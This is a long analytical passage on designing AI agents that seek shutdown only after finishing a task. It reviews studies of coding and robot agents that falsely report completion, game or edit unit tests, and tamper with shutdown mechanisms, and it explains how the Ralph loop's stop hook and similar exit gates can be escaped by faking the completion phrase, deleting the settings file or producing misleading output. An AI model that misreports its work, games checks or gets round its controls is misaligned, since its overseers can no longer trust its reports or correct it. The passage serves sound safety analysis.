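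Builders could make the delay grow with each rejection. If it starts at ten hours and doubles each time, honest work is again quicker than this learning faker's plan, and the delays add less than an hour to an honest agent's average time. This assumes that the check recognises repeat submissions from the same agent. Doubling also does little to deter a first fake, because whether one is worth trying before doing the work depends almost entirely on the length of the first delay.

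The agent acts on what it believes about the check, which may be wrong. If fakes pass 5% of the time but the agent thinks 10% pass, deterring it takes a delay of 9.5 hours instead of 3.4. Slime Mold Time Mold says that the machine will serve well as long as suicide is "marginally harder" than the task. In the model, a tiny margin is enough only because the agent knows every number exactly. The margin must be wide if the agent is guessing at those numbers or the builder is guessing about the agent.

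The agent has two other routes to shutdown, getting past the barrier and provoking its operators, and a longer delay makes both more attractive. Reinagel had a harmless version of this problem. The penalty had to be long enough to discourage guessing, but not so long that a frustrated rat quit and went back to its home cage, which it could do at any time. A shutdown-seeking agent with no such exit has more reason to look for one as the delay grows, so the long delays that a weak check requires are also the riskiest. Reducing the false-pass rate from 50% to 5% cuts the break-even delay from 107 hours to 3.4, so a better check is far more useful than a harsher penalty.

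### The agent that lingers

An agent that values steps towards shutdown for their own sake can fail in the opposite way, by never submitting anything. In the main example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state that earns nothing. From there it can reach a halfway state, where it loses 1 per step, and then the goal, which earns a large reward and sends it back to the ordinary state. Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 and the agent gets out of the ordinary state about once in a thousand steps. Repeating the full cycle then earns about 1 per step. Now suppose the builders' reward function mistakenly credits the halfway state with 50, a twentieth of the goal's value. By this mistaken measure, staying there forever earns 50 per step, while the full cycle still earns only about 1. The agent therefore stays, which is the worst possible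 result by the true measure. The paper proves that even a slight confusion of this kind causes this failure if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

People can introduce the mistake. In a common training method, people compare short clips of behaviour and the system infers from their choices what to reward. They tend to prefer clips in which the agent is making progress, so the system learns to reward making progress. An agent trained this way on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder on the way to a key that would complete the level, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

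Rewarding the steps toward a goal is most dangerous when the steps can be repeated but the goal can't be reached often. Shutdown can happen only once, while an AI translator can always polish a chapter again. Suppose the builders reward the agent for each hour of polishing, and a reward loses 1% of its value for every hour the agent has to wait for it. An endless stream of hourly rewards is then worth 100 times a single one, so if the agent gets more than a hundredth of the shutdown reward per hour, it never submits the translation.

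The design also loses its safety advantage if the agent lingers. The agent gains from staying on, so it has the same reason as the coffee robot to resist the off-switch, and a rejection delay doesn't punish it. There is little evidence that this would happen to a shutdown-seeking agent. The proof covers only the three-state example, the Atari agent was not seeking shutdown, and the paper discusses shutdown in a single hypothetical paragraph.

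One known way to avoid the trap, which the paper cites, is a method Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999 for adding rewards for progress without changing which behaviour is best. Roughly, the agent gains reward for each step forward and loses it for each step backward, so going round in circles earns nothing. The simplest precaution is to reward only the shutdown itself, but developers use progress rewards because agents learn faster with them, and an agent that gets no reward until a 100-hour job is over has very little to learn from.

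## Declaring the task finished early

An agent may also do the opposite of lingering and report the work finished while some of it remains. A conditional shutdown is most vulnerable to this when the report alone allows the shutdown. For example, the firm's control program might stop the translation agent as soon as the agent writes that the manual is complete, with no other check. A false report then takes seconds and is never rejected, so no rejection delay can deter it.

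Relying on an AI's own report that it has finished takes no extra work, and people already do it. A developer who hands a job to a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself) may read the closing report and little else. Five studies from 2026 measured how reliable such reports are, four with coding agents and one with agents that control a simulated robot. Nobody had given any of these agents a wish to be shut down, so the results can show only a limited amount about conditional shutdown.

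### Three causes of the same false report

Suppose the translation agent reports that the manual is complete, but an appendix is still in German. The firm would receive the same report in any of three cases. The agent may have *misjudged* its work and not noticed the appendix. It may have a *trained habit* of sounding finished, because whoever scored its answers during training preferred confident closing messages. Or it may *want to stop*, and have reported completion in order to be shut down.

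The three causes of a false report differ in what would change the report. An agent that misjudged its work will correct the report if somebody points out the problem with the appendix. A trained habit doesn't depend on what the report leads to. An agent that wants to stop will change its answer if the consequences change, so it would no longer claim to be finished if that led to another 200 pages of work. Conditional shutdown introduces only the wish to stop. Misjudgement and habit exist already, so any measured rate of false reports may mix all three.

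It is hard to tell from records of ordinary use why an agent declared a task finished early. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 logged sessions for places where a developer corrected or objected to a coding agent, and kept 16,118 episodes that the logs supported. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these, typically by claiming success too soon. Of the labels the model gave for the causes of the misreporting, 48% were "cannot determine", and the available labels did not include a wish to stop.

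The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of sessions or reports, so it leaves out problems that developers fix without complaining. The share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while complaints of all kinds became rarer per message. But misreporting accounts for a larger share of episodes in command-line sessions than in code editors (26.66% against 20.36%), and command-line sessions make up more of the later data. Within each setting, the rise is not statistically significant.

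### How much a claim of completion is worth

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) ran a more controlled test. They gave nine AI models 69 software projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps on the same code. In one project, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then upgrades it through successive versions of the language. Each step had a time limit of two to four hours, and a hidden test program, the verifier, judged the work after the agent stopped. Every model attempted every project four times.

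The agents seldom ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit, and for six of the nine models the median failed step left 77 to 93 minutes unused. Zeng and colleagues then had a model classify 2,157 final reports without telling it whether the work had passed. The agent declared the step complete and named no shortcoming in 52% of reports on failed steps and 73% of reports on passed steps. Such a report was only 1.4 times as likely after a passed step as after a failed one, so it is weak evidence that the step passed. The verifier failed 57% of the steps with such a report, compared with 65% of all steps. A builder who relied on these reports to decide when to shut agents down would accept unfinished work more often than finished work.

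The verifier was strict, which makes the reports look somewhat worse than they were. A step failed if it missed a single check, and in projects about speeding up code, a correct program failed if it was no faster than the reference solution. Some of the agents that claimed completion had nearly finished.

In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents controlled a simulated two-armed robot through 25 tasks, such as stacking blocks or hanging a mug on a rack. An agent could end an attempt with the command "done", which required a written report and an explicit claim of success or failure. A hidden verifier judged the result and never told the agent. Nine configurations, each a model with the software that connects it to its tools, made 75 attempts each. The table compares the results with those of Zeng and colleagues; some of the percentages are calculated from the published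 counts.

| Agents | Failed work claimed as complete | Successful work claimed as complete | Completion claims that were false | All work that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, nine models | 52% | 73% | 57% | 65% |
| Lyu and colleagues, nine configurations | 15% | 94% | 30% | 73% |
| – GPT-6 Astra with Codex CLI | 15% | 98% | 5% | 27% |
| – Claude Opus 5 with the benchmark's own software | 34% | 97% | 27% | 51% |
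| – Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 27% | 88% | 27% | 55% |

The 15% rate for all nine robot configurations is misleadingly low because 345 of their 491 failed attempts ended without any claim, nearly always when the agent hit a limit on time or commands. The agent claimed success in 74 of the other 146, or about half. The rates for single configurations also rest on small numbers. GPT-6 Astra's 15%, for example, is three false claims in 20 failures.

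If the completion check relied on the agent's own report, its false-pass rate would be the first column of the table, which ranges from 15% to 52%. Those rates come from agents that had nothing to gain by getting past a check, and an agent that lies on purpose can raise the rate to 100%.

### What the false claims look like

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a developer challenged an agent's report and the agent then admitted the error. Of the 339 disputed claims they could classify, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the work. The rest misreported what the agent had seen, credited work to the wrong place, or gave a faulty technical explanation.

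In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded to the project's main repository, but the pull request (a proposal to merge a set of changes) it was supposed to update drew on a contributor's separate copy, so the pull request was not updated. In another case, an agent was asked to offer a dropdown list of domains on a web page. It changed one form, saw the program build without errors, and reported "All changes are in place", but the controls for adding and editing entries on the same page were still plain text boxes. Both agents had done real work and run real checks, but the checks did not cover the missing part.

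Because these cases required a challenge and an admission, they show which false claims developers notice, not how common false claims are. To measure how common they are, Yang and colleagues separately examined 435 reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24%). That count includes wrong counts and faulty explanations, so the rate of false completion claims alone must be lower. The two studies of developers' sessions are not independent, because Yang and colleagues drew their cases from the misreporting episodes that Tang and colleagues had identified, and all their sessions come from a collection that the earlier study also used.

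In the case of the misdirected upload, the developer saw that the pull request still had conflicts and questioned the report. The agent then traced its mistake and delivered the work to the right place. If the word "Done" had shut the agent down, the developer would have been left with the conflicts and unable to ask the agent about them. In Tang and colleagues' data, only 1,504 episodes ended in a visible resolution. The agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91% of those, and noticed it by itself in 3%.

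### Admissions of failure

Agents' reports are more reliable when they admit that something is wrong. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that built or improved other AI agents to a customer's written requirements. It compared the coding agents' final reports with their own records, including test feedback they had received. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on agents built from scratch and 3 of 19 on agents tuned towards a measurable score. All nine claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure.

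Nine in 61 is a low rate given how bad the work was. The agents built from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on cases their builders had not seen. The study counted a report as unsupported only if the builder's own records contradicted it, so it would have missed any builder that was wrong about its work but had no such record.

The robot study has the same asymmetry. Its agents wrongly claimed success 74 times, and wrongly reported failure on only 2 of 184 successful attempts. A builder can therefore believe today's agents when they say that work remains. But under conditional shutdown, saying so keeps the agent running, so an agent that wants to stop would avoid saying it. The builder would then lose the most trustworthy part of the report.

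### Evidence about the causes

Much of the evidence suggests that agents stop early because they misjudge their work. The agents that Zeng and colleagues tested usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, but an agent's own tests repeat its misreadings of the task. One agent built a page-layout program that passed every public test but got the size of certain boxes wrong. Only two public tests covered those boxes, compared with 22 hidden tests. Failing and passing sessions also took about equally long, which suggests that agents stop when they think the work is complete. Some had good reason to think so. In Wang and colleagues' study, eleven agents built from scratch had development scores of 90 or more when their builders stopped, but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

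Sometimes the agent had evidence of the fault and stopped anyway. One agent noticed that its program gave an invalid number where the documentation required a zero, decided that this was acceptable because the older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. This might have been poor judgement or a bias towards finishing, and the outcome doesn't show which.

A trained habit is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards may favour replies that sound complete, because a model's honesty about its own work is harder to measure than working code, but they did not test this. Yang and colleagues cite a related example from another project, Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to simulate a software environment learned to insert assurances of success into its output. This raised its scores from an AI judge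 without making the simulation more accurate.

In 26% of failed steps, the agents in Zeng and colleagues' study honestly reported a specific failing test or missing feature and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. This is the closest evidence of a wish to stop, but a habit of handing work back after a reasonable effort would produce the same behaviour. The robot agents tended to do the reverse, with more than half of all attempts running until they hit a limit. The "done" command was available to them throughout, so their behaviour counts against a general wish to stop.

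### Why a wish for shutdown should make it worse

In both benchmarks, an honest report ended the run just as a false one did. A coding agent could stop after listing what was broken, and a robot agent could call "done" and report failure. Even an agent that badly wanted to stop would have had no reason to lie. Under conditional shutdown, reporting "finished" leads to shutdown and reporting "unfinished" leads to more work, so an agent can't stop early by reporting honestly.

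The agents that admitted a gap and stopped are the most likely to change their reports. If all of them had claimed completion instead, the share of failed steps with a clean report would have risen from 52% to 78%. Nobody knows how many would do this, but an agent whose only goal was shutdown would have no reason to admit the gap.

An agent that wants to stop also has a reason not to look for errors in its work. Suppose the translation agent has a finished draft and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it contains a serious error. Looking for the error would take 3 hours and fixing it another 30, so looking adds an expected 9 hours to the job. If the firm accepts reports without checking them, reporting now adds no time. If the firm instead audits every report, always finds the error, and imposes a rejection delay before the agent can fix it, the agent gains by looking first only if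 the delay is longer than 15 hours. If the firm audits half the reports, the delay must be longer than 60 hours. An agent that reports without looking isn't exactly lying, and its records would contain nothing that contradicts its report.

The prediction that wanting shutdown makes false claims of completion more common applies when the agent reports its own success and that report is rarely checked. Today's agents lose nothing when a hidden verifier rejects their work. A shutdown-seeking agent would lose a great deal if a reliable verifier rejected its work and shutdown was long delayed as a result, so it might check its work more carefully than today's agents do and make fewer false claims.

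Builders could make an agent's self-reports more reliable by comparing them with its records. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this. It flagged 87% of the false or unsupported claims in a sample of reports, and 91% of its flags were correct. If 13% of fakes got through, the break-even delay for the 100-hour job in the previous section's model would be about 13.5 hours. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the agents in the sample had no reason to hide anything from the detector. Yang and colleagues also warn that training agents against an imperfect detector may teach them to evade it.

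### An experiment that would measure the incentive

None of the five studies can separate the wish to stop from the other causes, but their methods could be adapted to do it. An experiment would need two copies of the same model, only one of which wants its run to end. If the copies did the work themselves, the one that wants to stop might also work less, which would confound the results. The experimenters could instead give both copies the same pieces of work by other agents, some that passed a hidden verifier and some that failed. Each copy would inspect the work and declare it finished or unfinished. The experimenters would vary which answer ends the run and which commits the copy to hours of further work.

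The three causes predict different results.

| Cause of false reports | Either answer ends the run | Only "finished" ends the run | Only "unfinished" ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudgement | Some errors | The same errors | The same errors |
| Trained habit | Too many "finished" | Too many "finished" | Too many "finished" |
| Wish to stop | No reason to lie | Bad work declared finished | Good work declared unfinished |

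The last column is the most informative, because habit and ordinary misjudgement should produce few false admissions of failure. Lyu and colleagues saw them in about 1% of successful attempts. If the true rate were 10% in the copy that wants to stop, about 100 pieces of successful work per condition would usually be enough to detect the difference. The middle column needs a larger sample, because false claims of completion are already common. Detecting a rise from 25% to 35% would take roughly 330 pieces of failed work per condition, and the nine robot configurations produced 491 in total. A further test could show both copies the verifier's result before they answer. This should remove most misjudgement, so any remaining false reports would come from habit or the wish to stop.

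It is difficult to make a model want to be shut down. Telling it in its instructions that it wants the run to end is easy, but the model may only be playing a role. Training it with a penalty for every step it keeps running would be closer to the proposed designs, and would also test whether such training produces the intended goal at all. Developers already use exit gates, software that keeps an agent running until it reports that it has finished or is found to have finished, but nobody has trained these agents to want shutdown.

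## Programs that keep an agent running until it reports completion

The best-known program of this kind is the "Ralph" loop for coding agents. It closely resembles a conditional shutdown because the agent can end its run only by passing a check. Since the agent has no desire to end its run, the loop shows how such a check can fail, but not how hard an agent seeking shutdown would try to get around it.

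### How the Ralph loop works

Software developer Geoffrey Huntley wrote the first version of the Ralph loop in about May 2025, according to VentureBeat's *How Ralph Wiggum went from The Simpsons to the biggest name*. The five-line script kept feeding a coding agent its own output, including errors, and Huntley named it after Ralph Wiggum, a dim but persistent boy in *The Simpsons*. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had turned the idea into an official plugin for its coding agent, Claude Code. The plugin's catalogue page, Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, lists 196,527 installs.

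The plugin relies on a *stop hook*, a script that Claude Code runs whenever the agent ends its reply and would otherwise hand control back to the user. *深入解析 Claude Code 的 Ralph Loop Stop Hook*, a Chinese-language guide to the code, goes through the script piece by piece:

1. The user gives the agent a task and an agreed phrase, such as "DONE", and may set a limit on the number of rounds. The plugin stores all of this in a small file in the project folder.
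2. The agent works until it considers its reply complete and tries to stop.
3. The hook runs and looks for the file. If there is no file, the agent stops as usual.
4. The hook compares the number of rounds so far with the limit. If the agent has reached the limit, the hook deletes the file and lets the agent stop, whatever state the work is in.
5. Otherwise, the hook takes the last passage of text the agent wrote and looks for the agreed phrase between two markers. If the phrase matches, the hook deletes the file and lets the agent stop.
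6. If it doesn't match, the hook adds one to the count, blocks the exit and gives the agent the same prompt again, with a reminder of the phrase that ends the loop.

The agent's files and the project's history survive from round to round, so it can build on what it did before.

The hook serves as the barrier, and the search for the phrase serves as the completion check. The end of the run corresponds to shutdown but is less final, because the user can type another request a minute later. According to VentureBeat, Huntley and Dexter Horthy, who runs an AI engineering firm, argue that a model pressed hard enough against its own failures will eventually "dream" a correct solution to escape the loop. Their argument applies the reasoning behind conditional shutdown to an ordinary coding model.

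### Why a false phrase is the cheapest way out

The hook's code only compares two pieces of text and doesn't run the tests or open the files, although VentureBeat describes the hook as verifying the agent's promise. If the required phrase is "ALL TESTS PASS", the hook lets an agent stop when it writes those words, even if half the tests are failing, and keeps an agent running if it accurately writes "all but one of the tests pass".

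The match has to be exact, apart from spacing. According to the guide, this prevents accidental exits. With looser matching, a character such as an asterisk in the phrase could match text the user never intended. Exact matching doesn't stop an agent from lying about completion, and no rejection delay can deter a deliberate lie, because the lie always passes.

The plugin's only defence against lying is an instruction to the agent, which the GitHub user remorses (2026) reproduces in *Claude Code ralph-loop markdown from anthropics/claude-code via opensrc*. The agent may write the phrase that ends the loop only when the phrase is completely true, even if the agent thinks it is stuck. The instruction includes the words "Do not output false promises to escape the loop". This may work well enough for a model that developers have trained to be honest and to follow instructions, but it would do little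 to stop a shutdown-seeking agent from lying.

Today's agents do sometimes end the loop by giving the completion phrase when the task isn't finished. *Ralph Wiggum Loop January 2026 Snapshot*, a set of community notes, lists "hallucinated 'done'" among the loop's common failures, but gives no rates. The previous section described agents making false reports when they had nothing to gain, which suggests that this failure isn't rare.

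### What the iteration limit does

The official plugin has no limit on rounds unless the user sets one. VentureBeat reports that users should always set one, such as 20 or 50, because a loop on an impossible task otherwise keeps spending money. *Ralph* (dial481, 2026), an independent version of the plugin, has a default limit of 30.

The limit counts only attempts to stop, regardless of time or progress. A shutdown-seeking agent could use up 50 rounds in a few minutes by answering each prompt with a single line, without doing any work or lying. This would be a quicker way to exit than completing the task.

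A limit on hours would be better. If the control program in the translation example stops the agent after 200 hours whatever happens, and honest work takes about 105, the agent's best option is still to translate. But if a task turns out to be impossible, the agent loses nothing extra by filling the 200 hours with fakes, so the limit gives it no reason to be honest.

The loop's settings file is another weak point. It sits in the project folder where the agent works, and the hook lets the agent stop if the file is missing. In dial481's version, the agent creates the file itself. An agent with permission to edit the folder could presumably delete the file. Developers can accept this because their agents aren't trying to escape the loop, but the builder of a shutdown-seeking agent would have to prevent it from tampering with any part of the mechanism that keeps it running.

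### A task that nobody can finish

Suppose a developer starts a Ralph loop with "ALL TESTS PASS" as the completion phrase, sets no iteration limit, forbids any change to the tests and leaves it unattended. One of the forty tests contacts a server that has been shut down. The agent fixes everything else, accurately reports the missing server and stops. The hook doesn't find the phrase, so it sends the same prompt again. The agent can't make that test pass, so an honest agent will keep writing the same report until something outside the loop intervenes.

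The loop could end if the developer cancelled it, the account ran out of credit, or the program crashed. The agent controls none of these, but it can falsely report completion or tamper with the completion check. If the agent wanted to be shut down, lying would be by far the mildest thing it might try.

The same thing happens with a stricter check. Suppose the translation firm's check accepts only 5% of fakes and adds a ten-hour delay after each rejection, which is more than enough to deter faking on an ordinary job. If the manual's last chapter is missing, honest work never passes. Faking takes an average of twenty attempts and nineteen delays, or 230 hours in total. The agent still fakes, because otherwise it would run forever. A rejection delay deters faking only by making it slower than honest work, which is impossible when honest work can never pass.

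The developer could have avoided the trap by choosing a phrase that covers both finishing and getting stuck, such as "ALL TESTS PASS OR I HAVE EXPLAINED WHY THEY CANNOT". The hook accepts only one phrase, so the developer couldn't have set a separate phrase for each case.

### What Claude said about the plugin

*Ralph Wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the plugin on the agent's behalf. It quotes a version of the instructions that tells the agent it "MUST NOT output a false promise statement" even if it believes the task is impossible. The author is terrified by the thought of being trapped in a careless request that nobody can satisfy. The author asked Claude Opus 4.5 to review the plugin, and the model called the language a "weaponization of its commitment to honesty" and judged it contrary to Claude's constitution, which sets out the principles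 Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

This is weak evidence about how the model regards the loop. The author's prompt asked for "possible model welfare concerns" and whether there were any plugins that Claude "would feel uncomfortable working under". A model that tries to be helpful will look for something to report. The author got the same concern every time, but the post describes no trial with a neutral question. A model's statement that it is uncomfortable also doesn't establish that it feels anything.

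The plugin keeps the agent in the loop by relying on its unwillingness to lie, so the more honest the agent is, the longer it will stay stuck on an impossible task. Anyone can check this against the code, and it doesn't depend on Claude's feelings. Claude was happy to redesign the plugin to do the same job with more trust in the agent.

In a later update, the author asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to try /goal, Anthropic's replacement for the loop. The model's review, dated June 2026, was mostly favourable. It described the old design's only exit as "a completion claim you might have to fake". Its one complaint about the new design was that when the model explicitly asked to stop, the reply gave no sign that anyone had registered the request. It recommended adding "...or document why it isn't achievable" to goals that run unattended. The same caution applies here, since the author had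 pointed the model to the earlier complaint and admitted putting in less effort this time.

### Letting something else judge the work

With /goal, the user writes a condition, such as "all tests in this folder pass", and a second model decides whether the agent has met it. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* quotes the Claude Code team's explanation that the agent then doesn't have to determine what is "good enough" and end the loop early. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, after each turn Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which returns one of three verdicts. "Met" ends the loop, and "not yet met" starts another turn, with the evaluator's reason as guidance. "Impossible" also ends the loop and records a failure. Fable 5's account doesn't mention this third verdict, which provides much of the exit that Fable 5 asked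 for.

The evaluator can't run commands or open files and judges only what has appeared in the conversation, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate. This is a much better check than looking for a phrase, because the agent has to show a test result as well as claim one. But the agent still supplies all the evidence, and one that wanted to end the run could supply evidence that looked right, using the evaluator's reason for each refusal to improve it.

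A developer can check whether a task is finished without relying on the agent's report. *Goal Loop*, part of the Strands Agents toolkit for building agents, lets the developer write a function that runs the tests and returns either a pass or the error messages. Its example allows the agent ten attempts.

| Exit gate | What releases the agent | Cheapest dishonest exit | Honest exit from an impossible task |
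|---|---|---|---|
| Ralph loop | The agreed phrase, or the limit on rounds | Write the phrase | None before the limit |
| /goal | A second model's verdict on the conversation | Produce misleading output | The verdict "impossible" |
| Strands Agents' test example | Tests that the program runs, or the limit on attempts | Work aimed at the tests | None before the limit |

A user of /goal can also write a limit into the condition, such as "or stop after 20 turns". The agent reports its progress against that limit, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the agent has reached it. If the agent goes several turns without using any tools, Claude Code pauses the loop and returns control to the user. This is a sensible precaution for an ordinary agent, but a shutdown-seeking agent that counted a pause as shutdown could bring one about just by not using tools for several turns.

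### What an honest exit should cost

The verdict "impossible" solves the problem of the missing server, but it gives an agent that wants to stop a reason to call every hard task impossible. If the evaluator sometimes wrongly accepted such a claim, the agent could fake impossibility instead of completion.

The firm could instead accept every admission of failure without judging whether it is correct, but keep the agent running for a fixed time before shutting it down. With the numbers used above, honest work gets the agent shut down in about 106 hours and faking in about 230. If an admission leads to shutdown after 150 hours, the agent will translate a complete manual, because that gets it shut down sooner than an admission would, and will report a missing chapter, because that gets it shut down sooner than faking would.

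The delay for admitting failure has to lie between the other two times, and that range can be narrow. It is empty once the rejection delay falls to the break-even delay, so a weak check needs a long rejection delay for any range to exist. The firm must also have a fair idea of how long the job should take. If it expects 100 hours and an honest translation needs 180, the agent will report failure on a manual that it could have translated. Still, this arrangement seems better than any of the three gates in the table, because it can make admitting failure the quickest way for the agent to be shut down when the task is impossible.

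### Two experiments with unfinished tasks

Researchers testing how AI models respond to shutdown in the middle of a task have mostly looked for the opposite problem, that of the coffee robot, which resists shutdown so that it can finish. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) used a setting that Palisade Research had devised. A model requests maths problems one at a time and submits all its answers at the end. When it requests the third problem, it learns that its next request will shut it down. If it obeys, it never submits its answers.

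The team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes of each version and counted how often the model went straight ahead with the shutdown.

| Version | Went straight ahead |
|---|---|
| No advance notice of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance notice, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| A clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
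| The original instructions, but shutdown comes only after the model submits its answers | 100% |

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 episodes each. The 7% in the first row overstates resistance because the team counted any other action as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early.

Google DeepMind attributes the behavior to conflicting instructions, with no clear indication to the models of which took priority. When Gemini failed to comply after advance notice, its written reasoning included the need to complete the task or save its progress. In 89% of those cases, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. A commenter on the post preferred the explanation that the model recognizes that avoiding shutdown would help with its task but gives more weight to explicit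 instructions. Both explanations predict the same result in this experiment, but different results for future models that give less weight to instructions. The team doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found that clear wording isn't always enough to keep a model from resisting shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The rates differed greatly between models and changed with the wording and position of the instruction. All the models named in the two studies date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

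### An agent that wants to finish and an agent that wants to stop

These models behaved as though they wanted to finish. An unfinished task gave them a reason to keep running, and they did not resist stopping once it was over. A shutdown-seeking agent would care about an unfinished task only because it delays shutdown. The models' resistance in the two experiments is therefore not evidence that such an agent would resist shutdown, nor does their perfect compliance after the task show that it would do the task properly. In the last version of the Google DeepMind experiment, shutdown came after the model submitted its answers, so the result measures its willingness to stop, not the quality of its answers.

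That version raises the question of whether the proposal is needed. The models did their work and then shut down when told to, as conditional shutdown is meant to ensure, without any wish to be off. As long as models follow clear instructions this reliably, a builder gains little by giving them such a wish. Offering shutdown as a reward would be useful only for an agent whose obedience the builder doubts.

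One finding does seem to carry over to shutdown-seeking agents. Schlatter and colleagues showed that some models will tamper with software that gets in the way of their goal, even when explicitly told to leave it alone. That software was the shutdown mechanism in the experiment, but for a shutdown-seeking agent it would be the exit gate, which the Ralph loop protects with the same kind of instruction. The comparison isn't exact, because the models in the experiment were also instructed to do the task, which may have seemed to justify the interference.

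Experimenters could run a simple version of the two-copy experiment proposed in the previous section by giving a Ralph loop an impossible task. They could tell both copies that the server is gone and count the rounds until each writes "ALL TESTS PASS". They wouldn't need a hidden verifier, because the sentence can't be true, and a copy that has just read that the server is gone is very unlikely to write it by mistake.

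## Gaming the check, rushed work and faults that appear after shutdown

A completion check that inspects the work as well as the agent's report forces the agent to deliver something. The firm in the translation example would always get a manual, but it could be a bad one. The agent might write it to suit the check, with careful translation where the editor is likely to look and boilerplate elsewhere. It might translate every page but stop correcting once the draft seems good enough to pass. Or the manual might give the wrong tightness for a bolt, which nobody notices until the bolt fails a year later. A better check can catch the boilerplate, and a higher pass mark can make the agent correct more errors, but the firm may discover the bolt error only when somebody uses the manual.

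### A condition met only to the letter

Goldstein and Robinson describe an AI assistant whose owner tells it to get milk from the corner store. The store has run out, so the assistant buys milk from another grocer, sells it to the corner store and buys it back. This follows the instruction exactly, but in a way no owner would want. They use the example to make a point about common sense, and note that recent language models seem to have some. The journal version adds that common sense alone wouldn't make an AI safe.

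Common sense helps an assistant that wants to do what its owner meant. But if a shutdown-seeking agent's shutdown depended on a receipt from the corner store, it could understand its owner perfectly and still resell the milk once it had the receipt. Understanding people better would also help it predict which receipts they would accept.

If the store had milk, the agent would buy it, since that is quicker. It takes the detour because the store has no milk and reporting this would keep it running. A check is therefore most likely to fail when honest work is slow or impossible.

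### How often agents have gamed a check

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures what AI agents do when they cannot complete a task honestly, using impossible versions of tasks from two established programming benchmarks. LiveCodeBench contains short programming problems, and SWE-bench contains faults in real software projects with many files. Each task comes with unit tests, small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected answer.

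A language model altered the tests so that they contradicted the written task. In one case, the correct answer was 2 but the altered test required 3. The "one-off" version of each task changed a single expected answer, while the "conflicting" version added a second test that contradicted the first. For the software projects, Zhong and colleagues checked that neither the known correct solution nor an empty one could pass the altered tasks, and discarded those that one of them passed (8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones).

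The researchers told the agents to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant an agent had broken its instructions. They gave each of eight models up to ten submissions per task, with feedback on failed tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off software projects and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off short problems. On the software projects, more capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

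The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, which their instructions forbade. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including code that returned a correct-looking answer only when a test ran it. Checking only whether the tests had changed would have missed that code.

Small changes to the setup made a large difference. The table shows results for the conflicting tasks.

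| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | o3, short problems | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, software projects | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, software projects | 55% | 50% |
| Option to flag the task for a human | GPT-5, software projects | 54% | 9% |
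| Option to flag the task for a human | o3, software projects | 49% | 12% |

The strictest instructions told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. They would have little effect on an agent whose only goal is shutdown, because it follows instructions only as a means of being shut down. The experiment also tested an option to flag a task, which ended the run at once. A shutdown-seeking agent would flag every task, possible or not. The models did only slightly worse on the ordinary, solvable tasks when they had this option, which suggests that they weren't looking for a way to stop. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated nearly as often with the option as without it.

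Zhong and colleagues also found that allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting software projects from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on solvable ones from 80% to 83%. They suggest that models become more inclined to cheat once honest attempts have failed. This matters for conditional shutdown, which also sends rejected work back to the agent.

These rates show that an agent may game a check against explicit instructions and without any wish to be shut down. A shutdown-seeking agent would have a further reason to do so on every task that takes longer to do than to fake. The rates are weak evidence of how often the same models would cheat on a task they could do honestly, and newer models have since replaced all eight.

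### Work that stops at the pass mark

An agent that never fakes anything can still deliver poor work, because quality beyond the pass mark doesn't bring shutdown closer. Suppose the translation agent's first draft has 100 errors scattered at random over 200 pages, and it can correct four errors an hour. The editor reads ten pages and accepts the manual if they contain no more than five errors. If a rejection delays the agent by 100 hours, its best plan is to correct the draft until about 45 errors remain and then submit it. The manual then has a 97% chance of passing. Correcting another 20 errors would take five hours and reduce the expected delay from rejection by only about two and a half hours.

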